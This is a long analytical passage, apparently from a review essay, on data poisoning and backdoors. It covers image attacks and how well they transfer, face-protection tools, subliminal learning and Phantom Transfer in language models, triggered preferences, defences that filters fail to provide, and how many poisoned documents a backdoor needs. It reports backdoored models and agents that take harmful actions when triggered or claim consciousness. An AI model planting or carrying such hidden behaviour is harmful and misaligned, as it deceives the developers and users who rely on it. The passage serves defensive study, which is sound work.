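| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

An appendix to the paper gives lower fine-tuning figures for four of these attacks, but the same figures for Bullseye Polytope. That attack is the sceptics' best single comparison, because it succeeded ten times as often on the network the attacker had as on networks the attacker didn't have.

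Witches' Brew was the exception when victim models were trained from scratch. It alters images so that training on them pushes the parameters in the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label would. It succeeded 45% of the time on a ResNet-18, but transferred less well to other architectures, succeeding 25% of the time on a MobileNetV2 and 8% on a VGG11.

Training from scratch does not always protect a model either. On TinyImageNet, an image dataset with 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of trials and Witches' Brew in 32%, with only 250 poisons among 100,000 images. However, the attacker knew the model's architecture in that test.

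### Later tests

These figures are six years old, and recent work has refined them more than overturned them. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reused the benchmark's attacks to study which targets are vulnerable. They used the method behind Witches' Brew, with a budget of 1%, to try to get each of 100 pictures of aeroplanes misclassified as every other class. The average success rate was 79%. The attack worked in all eight trials in 59% of cases, but less than 40% of the time in 17% of cases.

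That average is far above the 45% reported in 2020 for the same attack on the same architecture. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Xu and colleagues trained for 40 passes over the data instead of 200 and used only aeroplanes as targets. This tends to support the original complaint about test settings.

Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks and recorded how consistently they classified each picture correctly during training, to predict which targets would resist the attack. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 most consistently classified aeroplanes and 94% of the time on the 50 least consistently classified. Part of this gap may not be due to the poison, because across all classes a clean network already gave the attacker's preferred answer in about one case in eight, and the paper reports removing those cases only from a later analysis.

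Both sides can use this result. A sceptic can say that high average success rates include many targets on which the attacks fail. But an attacker who can choose among targets will pick an easy one, as the attacker in the coin game did by looking for a coin near the learner's switching point. On another architecture, VGG-13, Bullseye Polytope never succeeded on the most consistently classified pictures but succeeded on about two thirds of the least consistently classified. A defender can use the same measure of consistency to find the vulnerable pictures first, although it failed on TinyImageNet, where the networks had too few images per class to learn well.

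All of these attackers knew the victim's architecture. Xu and colleagues left out unknown victims because the 2020 benchmark had already shown a severe drop, so their work relies on that finding rather than retesting it. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) leaves clean-label poison and deep architectures to future work.

Benchmarks in neighbouring areas show the same pattern. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) tested backdoors in models trained jointly by organisations that each hold different facts about the same people. It found that the backdoors were less successful on realistic data than originally reported, and that some reduced the model's ordinary accuracy, which would reveal the attack. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed hundreds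 of papers on the transfer of attacks against finished models and concluded that the lack of a standard test may have biased the results.

Defences depend on the setting as much as attacks do. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, tested 15 defences against five attacks and found that success on simple benchmarks did not carry over to realistic ones. Anyone who dismisses attacks because they work only in the laboratory has to apply the same standard to defences.

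Some newer poisons transfer well. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports an average accuracy drop of 68% on four architectures other than the surrogate's, though the whole training set was altered. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), backdoors transferred easily among three related transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT), but generally less well to those transformers from an LSTM, an older kind of network.

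### The defender moves last

Even poison that works on every current model may stop working later. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) studies tools that add faint distortions to people's photographs before they post them online. If a company trains a face recogniser on the altered photographs, it should fail to recognise the same person in an ordinary picture. Here the person posting the photographs is the attacker and the company is the defender.

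Suppose a woman posts 50 altered photographs in 2020, and a company collects them. In 2021 the company obtains a model that the alterations don't fool. The company can now match her face using the old photographs alone, because her face has hardly changed. Even a perfect new tool wouldn't protect her, because she can't alter the pictures the company already holds. The poison in those pictures has to defeat every model the company might use for as long as she looks much the same.

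The company can get such a model by waiting for better ones to appear, even if it doesn't know that anyone has altered the photographs. Because the tools are public, it can also run them on other people's pictures and train a model to ignore the distortions. The woman can't adapt in the same way because she never sees the company's model or learns whether her poison worked.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two such tools, Fawkes (downloaded more than 500,000 times) and LowKey, on over 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each trial, they altered all of one celebrity's training pictures, and they averaged the results over 20 celebrities. The tools worked against an ordinary recogniser called WebFace, whose error rate was 55–77% on protected people and 8% on everyone else.

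The researchers then fine-tuned WebFace on clean and altered pictures of 265 other celebrities. Its error rate on protected people fell to its error rate on the average person. They also trained a detector on pictures of 25 people, and it caught 99.8% of the altered pictures of 20 new people with almost no false alarms. A company that also had clean pictures could use the detector to discard the poisoned ones.

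The waiting strategy worked too, though less completely. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate only of WebFace, the surrogate used to design it. An update in April 2021 fooled a newer surrogate 100% of the time and transferred to several established recognisers. But it failed on MagFace and on a version of CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, that the researchers had adapted to faces. LowKey fooled MagFace, but the adapted CLIP model misidentified only 16% of LowKey users' pictures.

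Upgrading Fawkes could not restore protection for people who had used the old version. When half of a person's pictures carried the old distortion and half the new one, the newer surrogate's error rate was 6% rather than 100%. A single unaltered picture online also weakened the protection considerably.

This is weaker evidence about waiting than it first appears, because MagFace came out a month before the Fawkes update and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The poison failed on unfamiliar models that already existed. To cover a longer period, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used evasion attacks, altering test images to fool four networks from 2015 or earlier and then trying the images on later ones. Accuracy fell from 76% to 8% on a network from December 2015 and from 83% to 57% on a vision transformer from October 2020. Later networks were generally more resistant, with some reversals,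 but losing 26 percentage points is still serious.

A better attack can also make old surrogates useful again. With ResNet-50 and VGG16 as surrogates, two of the four networks in the 2015 group, *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports average success rates of 90% and 98% on unseen networks, including transformers. So part of the decline came from the attack method rather than the progress of models, though a better attack doesn't help someone whose pictures a company collected years ago.

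Later work on protective poison has gone as predicted. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) found that an update to Glaze, a tool meant to stop models from imitating an artist's style, did not improve protection against someone who first cleaned the images with upscaling software. *ARMOR* (2025) showed that ordinary data augmentation weakens unlearnable examples, and proposed noise designed to survive it. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) proposes a countermeasure for trainers that searches up to 18 kinds of image transformation for those that most raise the loss on protected images, since these are likely to break the shortcut in the noise.

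Pretraining weakened the older noise on convolutional networks, and it seems to protect transformers even more. In tests by Li and colleagues, one older method left a pretrained transformer with over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) found that existing methods largely failed when the trainer kept pretrained layers fixed, especially the early layers.

### One success or total protection

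The argument about moving last is strongest against an attacker who must protect every image. The woman with the photographs loses if even one later model recognises her. If her poison had an independent 90% chance of fooling each of ten later models, it would fool all ten only about 35% of the time. New tools don't solve this problem. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) reports distortions that work on six recognition models whichever surrogate model produced them, but all six models already existed when the distortions were made.

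A low success rate can still be enough for a criminal who needs only one compromised model. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on only 8.5% of unknown victims in the common benchmark. At that rate, a criminal who attacks ten companies has a 59% chance of at least one success if the outcomes are independent. The chance is lower if the companies all start from the same pretrained network, because their models would tend to resist or fail together. Ten attempts on a single company would need ten times the poison, which in that benchmark is 10% of the company's fine-tuning data.

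An attacker can make a poison more likely to transfer by designing it on several surrogates. In tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, with 250 poisons among 2,500 images, this raised the success of feature collision on unknown victims from 17% to 69%, though success on the known victim fell from 93% to 79%. With 50 poisons, success on unknown victims rose from 7% to about 20%. The paper doesn't list the surrogates, so some may have shared an architecture with the "unknown" victims. Still, low transfer from one surrogate is a poor guide to what a better-prepared attacker can do.

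This attacker also has less need for an attack that keeps working. If a poisoned malware detector lets one program through, a better detector next year doesn't undo the break-in. And he has no reason to publish his tool, so the defender can't easily train against it.

New poison is more useful to an attacker when the victim needs new data. A face recogniser can still be trained on old photographs, but a malware detector that ignored recent files would miss recent malware. Its owner has to keep accepting new examples, and each update gives the attacker another chance to poison the training data.

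## Whether poison crosses between families of language models

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect in language models that they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to adopt a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it write something unrelated, such as continuations of number lists. Then they fine-tuned a student model on that output. The student sometimes picked up the trait, although the output never mentioned it. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers also found it in a Qwen model and a Gemma model.

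This would be nearly ideal poison, because someone checking the lists of numbers for references to cats would find none. The teacher would be the attacker's surrogate and the student would be the victim. But the effect seemed to be seriously limited, because it fell to near zero when the teacher and student came from different base models, the pretrained networks that developers fine-tune. For example, when Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen student on text from GPT-4o, the student learned almost nothing of the trait.

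### Why a shared starting point should matter

A short calculation shows why the base model might be decisive. Let $\theta_0$ be the base model's parameters, and treat the teacher's love of cats as a small change $\Delta$ to them. On an input $x$, the teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about $J_x\Delta$, where $J_x$ is a table of how strongly each output responds to each parameter. Suppose the student also starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one small gradient step, of size $\varepsilon$, to bring its output closer to the teacher's. For a squared-error loss, it moves by

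$$\text{step} = \varepsilon\, J_x^{\top} J_x \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \text{step} = \varepsilon\, \lVert J_x \Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so a small step never moves the student's parameters further from the teacher's. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. If imitating the teacher on numbers changes the student at all, it also moves the student towards the parameters that produce the teacher's preference for cats.

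A student with a different base model has its own parameters and table of responses. A parameter that affects cats in one network may affect punctuation in the other, so the guarantee no longer holds. The cosine in the attacks on digit classifiers measured the same kind of mismatch.

On this account, subliminal poison poses little risk to a developer who pretrains a model privately, because no attacker can get a teacher that shares the model's starting point. Developers who fine-tune a public model don't have this protection.

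Later experiments found a small amount of transfer between mismatched models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested whether preferences transferred through number sequences between small Pythia and OLMo models that differed in starting parameters, pretraining text or architecture. The effect, averaged over six preferences for animals, trees and colours, was statistically significant in every condition.

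*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives a better idea of how large the effect is between families. The researchers told a Qwen model to love cats, had it write a million number sequences, and trained two student models on them. The Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 before training.

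Skills may be harder to transfer than preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on the answers of a teacher with the same base model got better at counting letters, gaining about 17 percentage points in one set-up and 32 in another. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers stayed at 9.5%, level with its control, although direct training on letter counting raised the same model to 81%.

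Subliminal learning can occur without a shared base model, but the effect is then weak or absent when the training data consists of numbers. An attacker who wanted to poison another developer's model needed data that transmitted the effect better than numbers did.

### From numbers to ordinary answers

Phantom Transfer uses natural language instead. Draganov and colleagues released the attack in February 2026 and have since revised the paper. They told a teacher model to admire a target, then had it give very short answers to everyday instructions from a public collection of about 52,000. The four main targets, which the researchers say they chose arbitrarily, were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or that a language model classified as favourable to it.

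The remaining data look like ordinary examples for teaching a model to be brief. In the pro-UK set, for example, the answer to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit is just "59°".

Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, Google's Gemma 3, and the open model OLMo 2 on these answers. They then asked each student, in 50 different wordings, for its favourite religion, president, historical leader or country. The table gives the percentage of replies that named the target.

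| Teacher | Target | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Catholicism | 80 | 66 | 62 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 | Reagan | 84 | 76 | 92 | 74 |
| Gemma 3 | Stalin | 16 | 65 | 18 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 | United Kingdom | 44 | 46 | 34 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 96 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 92 | 42 | 34 | 68 |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 90 | 62 | 10 | 28 |

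Students trained on clean answers from the same teachers named the target at most 2% of the time. The poisoned students rarely named Catholicism, Reagan or the United Kingdom when asked for their least favourite, so they had not just learned to repeat a name.

The poison crosses between families. When Gemma 3 wrote the data, GPT-4.1 mini named the target in 63% of its answers on average, compared with 52% for Gemma 3 itself. When GPT-4.1 wrote the data, the effect varied widely with the model trained on it. Excluding the Stalin data, which had almost no effect on any model, GPT-4.1 named the target 93% of the time, OLMo 2 45%, GPT-4.1 mini 41% and Gemma 3 18%. Draganov and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 refused to play an admirer of Stalin, in which case the data would have held no poison to transfer.

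The paper gives 51% as the average over all 32 poisoned runs, but the figures in its tables average 44%. The 51% matches the average for the 16 runs with Gemma 3 as the teacher, the half in which transfer between families was more successful.

Individual numbers are also less precise than they look, because the researchers trained each student only once per condition. A second, broader score also accepts related answers, such as "Christianity" for Catholicism. It should never be lower than the narrow score, but in several cases it is, once by 16 points, presumably because the two scores come from separate sets of answers. A 15-point difference between two cells of the table may be due to chance, though the difference between poisoned and clean training is far too large for that.

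### Other targets and side effects

Transfer depends heavily on the target. In a further test, GPT-4.1 mini wrote data in favour of 30 public figures, one at a time, and three sizes of Gemma 3 learned from it. The rate at which each student model named the figure changed by ten percentage points or less for 20 to 25 of the 30, depending on the student. The large shifts were mostly towards people the models already tended to prefer, such as Marie Curie, Nelson Mandela and Albert Einstein, while the rates for Al Capone and Pablo Picasso did not rise.

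This is partly because half of the questions asked for the greatest mathematician, philosopher, explorer or similar figure, and Picasso is a poor answer to those however much one admires him. Still, an attacker who has a particular person in mind can't count on success.

The effect extends beyond public figures, countries and religions to a model's claims about itself. Llama 3.1 8B, from yet another family, claimed to be conscious in 56% of its answers after training on data meant to produce that claim, compared with 16% after clean training. Data meant to make it claim superior intelligence raised the share of answers making that claim from 10% to 100%. These were yes-or-no questions, so a general tendency to answer "yes" would raise both scores.

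The data can also come from more than one teacher. When GPT-4.1 mini was trained on answers drawn half from Gemma 3 and half from GPT-4.1, it named Catholicism 44% of the time, the United Kingdom 44%, and Reagan 22%. The Reagan figure is lower than with either teacher alone, but the clean control scored zero on all three.

Draganov and colleagues also made the preference depend on a trigger. They combined 25,000 clean examples with 25,000 poisoned ones. In the poisoned examples, a model told to admire Reagan had reworded the questions, and a model that admired Catholicism had written the answers. All four students then favoured Catholicism more when a question mentioned Reagan. Mentioning the United States had a similar but weaker effect, so the trigger was not precise. The reverse pairing, with Catholicism as the trigger for admiring Reagan, worked much worse.

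Gemma 3's poisoned answers also reduced the students' general ability. After training on them, GPT-4.1 mini scored 23–36% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 56% after training on Gemma 3's clean answers. Gemma 3's own score fell from 43% to 9–27%. These poisoned answers transferred best between families, but a developer who knew what score to expect would notice the drop. GPT-4.1's poisoned answers lowered the students' scores by at most 14 points but transferred less well.

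### Eleven defences

Draganov and colleagues tried eleven defences that filter or rewrite the data before training. One of them deletes a random tenth of the examples and serves only as a baseline, so the count slightly overstates how much the attack was tested. The others include a search for words that appear unusually often, a language model that judges each example, and a paraphraser that rewrites every answer. The word search and the judge each came in two versions. In the "oracle" version, the defender had help that no real defender could expect. The judge received a full description of the attack and its target, and the word search had a clean copy of the data for comparison.

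The filters work against cruder poison. Both the word search and the judge caught a standard backdoor that relies on a nonsense word, and the oracle versions caught data that gave a model the persona of Hitler. Against Phantom Transfer, every version of both filters flagged at most 6% of the examples, about the same share as in clean data.

Every example in these sets was poisoned, so the attack "survives" a filter that removes 6% only in the sense that the other 94% is still there. The attackers had also cleaned the data in advance with GPT-5.1 mini, the same model that later acted as the judge. A defender whose judge misses the same examples as the attacker's model will probably find little, and a different model might find more.

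The defences that changed the data substantially are the most informative. The table again shows the percentage of answers that named the target, here for GPT-4.1 mini trained on Gemma 3's poisoned answers.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 76 | 65 | 46 |
| Random removal of 10% | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
| Judge told about the attack | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 |
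| Paraphrasing | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |

The paper calls the reductions from the oracle judge and from paraphrasing marginal, which is fair for the judge but not for paraphrasing. Paraphrasing cut the Reagan score from 78% under random removal to 24% and roughly halved the score for Catholicism. Across all four students and all four targets, the average score was 56% after random removal, 48% after the oracle judge and 36% after paraphrasing. Paraphrasing therefore removed about a third of the effect, though 36% is still far above the clean level of nearly zero.

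The classifier was a small Gemma 3 model trained on examples of the same poison it had to detect. It sorted examples into five kinds, clean data and the four poisons. Its accuracy was 40% according to the paper's appendix, or about 30% according to the main text, compared with 20% for guessing. It was best at recognising the Stalin data, and stopped only that attack. Four other methods, which look for unusual examples in a numerical representation of the text, left the scores between 30% and 82%.

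The results here are also quite noisy. Deleting a random tenth of the data should weaken the poison slightly, if it has any effect, but with OLMo 2 as the student it raised the score for Stalin from 2% to 35%. It is therefore safer to compare defences by their averages than by individual results.

Draganov and colleagues found nothing suspicious in the examples themselves, but they did not test whether human reviewers who read many of them would notice a pattern. Audits of the finished models sometimes detected the attack.

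The current title claims only that data poisoning "can survive" data-level defences, and the paper presents its result as an existence proof. The evidence supports that claim, but it does not show that such defences are generally useless, or even that they make no difference to this attack. The paper adds that even the basic judge should be useful against other poisoning attacks.

### What carries the preference across

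Researchers still disagree about why ordinary answers transfer a preference between families when numbers barely do. One explanation is that all language models learn similar associations from similar human writing. One of the pro-UK examples that the oracle judge caught answers a request for two liquids with "Tea. Rain." In the pro-Stalin set, a slogan for a clothing brand is "Forge Ahead." Any model trained on enough text about Britain or Soviet industry will connect such words with those subjects, whoever built it.

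The effect of the type of instruction fits this account, since a story gives the teacher far more room to choose its words than a sum does. In a test with Catholicism as the target, 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as telling a story, made Gemma 3 name the target more than half the time. The same number of answers to more restricted questions made it do so less than 20% of the time.

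But suggestive words are not the whole explanation. Removing the examples that the oracle judge considered suggestive hardly reduced the effect, and rewording every answer left much of it in place. The cause of the remaining effect must be spread thinly over many examples or lie in the choice of content, which a paraphrase preserves.

Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal effects in your data*, propose a general mechanism based on log-linearity. In outline, the idea is that an instruction such as "love the UK" shifts the logarithm of each answer's probability by an amount that is roughly a product of two lists of numbers, one for the instruction and one for the answer:

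$$\log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{instruction}) - \log P(\text{answer}) \approx a_{\text{instruction}} \cdot b_{\text{answer}}.$$

Because logarithms add, tiny shifts accumulate. Suppose an admirer of the UK is on average 1.02 times as likely as a neutral writer to give each answer in a data set. No reader could classify a single answer on that basis, but over 1,000 independent answers the factor is $1.02^{1000}$, or about 400 million. Training adds up the loss over all the examples, so it can respond to a signal that no filter working on one example at a time can detect. If two models assign similar lists to the same answers, the data will push both in the same direction.

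That would explain why removing the most obvious examples achieves so little. It also suggests that testing the dataset as a whole would be a better defence. A classifier that is right 40% of the time is nearly useless for picking out individual examples, but its combined results on thousands of them could probably show that the set is poisoned. The defender would still have to suspect the right target, since a test for love of the UK might not detect love of Stalin.

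*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank et al., 2026) offers a more specific account of what the student learns. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model writes can make it express a trait. On this account, fine-tuning gives the student the equivalent of the teacher's steering vector because it helps the student predict the teacher's text.

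Blank and colleagues found that traits which steering could not induce, such as a love of raccoons or frogs, did not pass through subliminal learning either. The correlation between how well steering induced a trait and how well subliminal learning passed it on was 0.75. A model's own steering vector also reduced its loss on text it had written with the trait, including text with no visible connection to it. This worked less reliably between different models. Blank and colleagues conclude that part of each vector is specific to the model, and that subliminal learning from unrelated data depends on that part.

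This fits the weak transfer through numbers. It could also fit Phantom Transfer if ordinary language engages the part of the vector that models share, but that is an inference these experiments didn't test.

Draganov and colleagues ran an experiment that at first sight counts against this. They used a steering vector instead of an instruction to make a small Gemma 3 model favour a target, then trained Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 on its unfiltered output. The bias in the text was obvious. For example, one answer about why animal habitats matter praised "God's beautiful design". Yet the students usually named the target or a related term less than 20% of the time, and never more than 26%. Larger teachers and other ways of applying the vector gave similarly poor results.

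The experiment shows that openly favourable text does not guarantee a strong effect, which counts against any account based only on suggestive words. It is weaker evidence about steering-vector distillation, because it varied how the teacher produced the data, while Blank and colleagues describe what a student learns. A student could learn something like a steering vector from a teacher that was acting on a written instruction. In their first accounts of the experiment, the researchers drew a broader lesson, but an appendix to the revised paper now says that other ways of steering might transfer well.

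The training method may matter too. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the original effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Draganov and colleagues used LoRA for their open models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes GPT-4.1. We therefore can't tell from their results whether a developer who updates all the parameters would be equally vulnerable.

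### What this adds to the transfer argument

Phantom Transfer strengthens the premise that an attacker does not need to know the victim model. It shows that a teacher model from one developer can plant a preference in another developer's model. Subliminal learning failed to do this more because its data were lists of numbers than because of any general barrier between language models. The main reason to rely on a private base model as protection against covert poison in fine-tuning data therefore no longer holds.

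The evidence from GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 adds less to the claim about architectures, because although the models come from different developers, all are transformers that learned from large amounts of human writing. If shared associations carry the poison, similar pretraining text may matter more than similar design. A model with a new architecture and the usual training text might be just as vulnerable, while a transformer trained on very different text might not be. The experiments do not distinguish the effect of architecture from the effect of pretraining text.

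The larger reservation is that the attacker controlled so much of the fine-tuning data. Every example was poisoned in the main experiments, and half were in the backdoor test. The image attacks that critics considered unrealistic poisoned 1%. Success depended on the share of poisoned data, so hiding a few of these examples in a large clean set is a different and harder attack. The main experiments also all taught the students to give very short answers, and covered only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

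An attacker could plausibly control all of the fine-tuning data. When a company fine-tunes its model on a ready-made set of synthetic answers, whoever produced the set has that control, and they don't need to know which companies will download it. Certificates based on voting don't help when every example is poisoned, because every voting model learns the same preference.

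## How much poison is needed, and whether scale protects

In most of the Phantom Transfer experiments, the attacker controlled at least half of the fine-tuning data. Someone who plants text on the public web, hoping that a developer will collect it for pretraining, controls only a tiny part of the data. Whether such an attacker can do harm depends on how the amount of poison needed grows with the size of the training set.

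Earlier work on poisoning pretraining data assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, and the number of documents grows in proportion to the set. If the effect of poison depends on its share, the largest training sets are hard to poison, because few attackers can place that much text. The Lethal Dose Conjecture also suggests that scale protects, since it implies that the number of poisoned examples a learner can tolerate grows with the training set.

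If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger training set gives no protection. It may even help the attacker, because a developer who collects more text has to take it from more places.

### 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the two possibilities. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of the best ratio for a given amount of computation, so the larger models also trained on far more clean text.

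The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appears. The table shows what 250 documents amount to at each size.

| Model size (parameters) | Training set (tokens) | Poisoned share with 250 documents |
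|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The paper gives the first and last shares, and the other two follow from its average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results, which measures how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded by then. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise was above 200 for every model size.

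In these runs the model and the training set grew together, so a larger model's ability to learn from fewer examples might have offset the dilution of the poison. To separate these effects, the researchers also trained the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the usual amount of text. The attack still worked about equally well, so the amount of clean text made little difference, at least for these smaller models.

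The same pattern held for a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, varying the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far, regardless of their share of the data.

The number of poisoned examples needed also stayed roughly constant in fine-tuning. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned to switch to German, the backdoor passed 80% success between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That range is 5–9% of the smallest set and less than 0.1% of the largest.

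The number of poisoned examples needed is called near-constant because it grows slightly with the size of the dataset. For another fine-tuning experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers fitted a formula to the results and estimated that reaching 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. They warn that other formulas would fit the same data, so these estimates are only a rough guide to how slowly the number grows.

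The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training settings, so 250 is not a universal constant, even for one type of behaviour. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, raised that number from 20 to 90.

### What the 250-document result leaves open

A pretrained model normally goes through further training before release, to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not establish whether their backdoors would survive realistic training of this kind, and their small-scale tests suggest that some would not. They took models with the German backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples considerably weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 reduced its success rate to almost zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter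 model.

They also tested only a few simple behaviours, and raise the possibility that more complex ones need more poison. A backdoor that makes an agent take a particular harmful action in a particular situation is much more complex than one that makes a model write gibberish.

Still, the result means a developer can't call an attack impractical merely because the attacker's documents make up a millionth of the training set.

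### A preference that depends on share

Phantom Transfer gave the opposite result. Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 on mixtures of pro-Catholic poison and clean answers, and 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000. The second mixture had twice as much poison, but the share was 40% in both, and the researchers conclude that the share determines how well the attack works.

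This test is much smaller than the one with 72 models. It covers one target and one student model, and its two sets differ in size by only a factor of two, compared with 100 in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues. It shows that the number of poisoned examples needed is not fixed for every kind of poison, but it doesn't show how the poisoned share would matter in a set of a million examples.

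The difference may arise because clean data counteract some kinds of poison but not others. Clean documents hardly ever contain a rare trigger phrase, so they don't teach the model how to respond to it. But a general liking for Catholicism can affect any answer, so every clean answer teaches the model to respond as someone without that liking would.

A simple formula makes the idea more precise. Suppose $m$ poisoned examples and $c$ clean ones bear on the same situation, and the model can't tell them apart. The loss on these examples is lowest if the model behaves in the poisoned way with probability

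$$p = \frac{m}{m + c}.$$

For the two mixtures above, $2{,}000/5{,}000$ and $4{,}000/10{,}000$ both equal 0.4. For a rare trigger, $c$ is zero, so $p$ is 1 no matter how much clean text the training set contains. The model still needs enough examples to learn the association, which would explain why 250 documents succeed where 100 fail. The formula is not meant to predict success rates, because real examples are relevant to each other to different degrees.

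Another result from Draganov and colleagues fits this account. They combined strongly poisoned answers to open-ended requests with either clean or weakly poisoned answers to narrow factual questions. The model acquired the preference more strongly when the factual answers were weakly poisoned than when they were clean. The experiment can't show whether the weak poison strengthened the preference or the clean answers weakened it.

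### Has anyone tested the explanation?

No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. A researcher could do so by planting the same preference twice, once with a rare trigger and once without, and varying the amount of clean data in both cases. Draganov and colleagues built a version of Phantom Transfer with a trigger, but reported results only for an even mix of poisoned and clean examples.

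*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test. It varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 fine-tuning runs, using a backdoor that makes an agent take a harmful action when a trigger is present. Whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, and it never did with fewer than 750, even when those made up nearly half of the set. But the balance between poisoned and clean examples affected what the agent did without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successfully backdoored agents also misbehaved on ordinary requests.

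As the explanation predicts, the clean examples, which never included the trigger, did little to reduce the behaviour when the trigger was present but reduced it considerably in ordinary conversation. However, the experiment tested one harmful action, not a broad attitude, so it supports only half of the comparison.

This explanation seems too simple, because Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data without the trigger gradually weakens a backdoor. When they placed all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero. Clean data may appear to have no effect in the main experiments because the poison was spread throughout training, so the model kept receiving new poisoned examples.

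The content of the clean examples also matters. In the Llama experiment, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and some of the clean examples showed the model refusing such requests. The researchers always used equal numbers of these refusals and poisoned examples. They increased only the clean examples of harmless instructions a hundredfold, and those have little to do with refusing. The experiment therefore does not show whether a hundred times as many refusals would have made the attack harder.

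### A threshold for attacks on accuracy

An availability attack aims to make the model wrong about ordinary inputs, so nearly all the clean data counteracts it. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied attacks in which the attacker chooses a bad model for training to produce. They showed that poison can produce that model only if the ratio of poisoned to clean examples exceeds a threshold, which depends on the model chosen.

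The reasoning can be followed by hand for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Training stops where the gradient is zero, so for it to stop at the bad model, the gradient from the poisoned examples must exactly cancel the gradient from the clean ones. The number of poisoned examples needed therefore depends on how large a gradient each one can contribute.

Let $t$ be an example's score under the bad model, counted as positive if the model agrees with the example's label and negative if it doesn't. If all the model's parameters grow slightly in proportion, the loss on this example falls at the rate

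$$\frac{t}{1 + e^{t}}.$$

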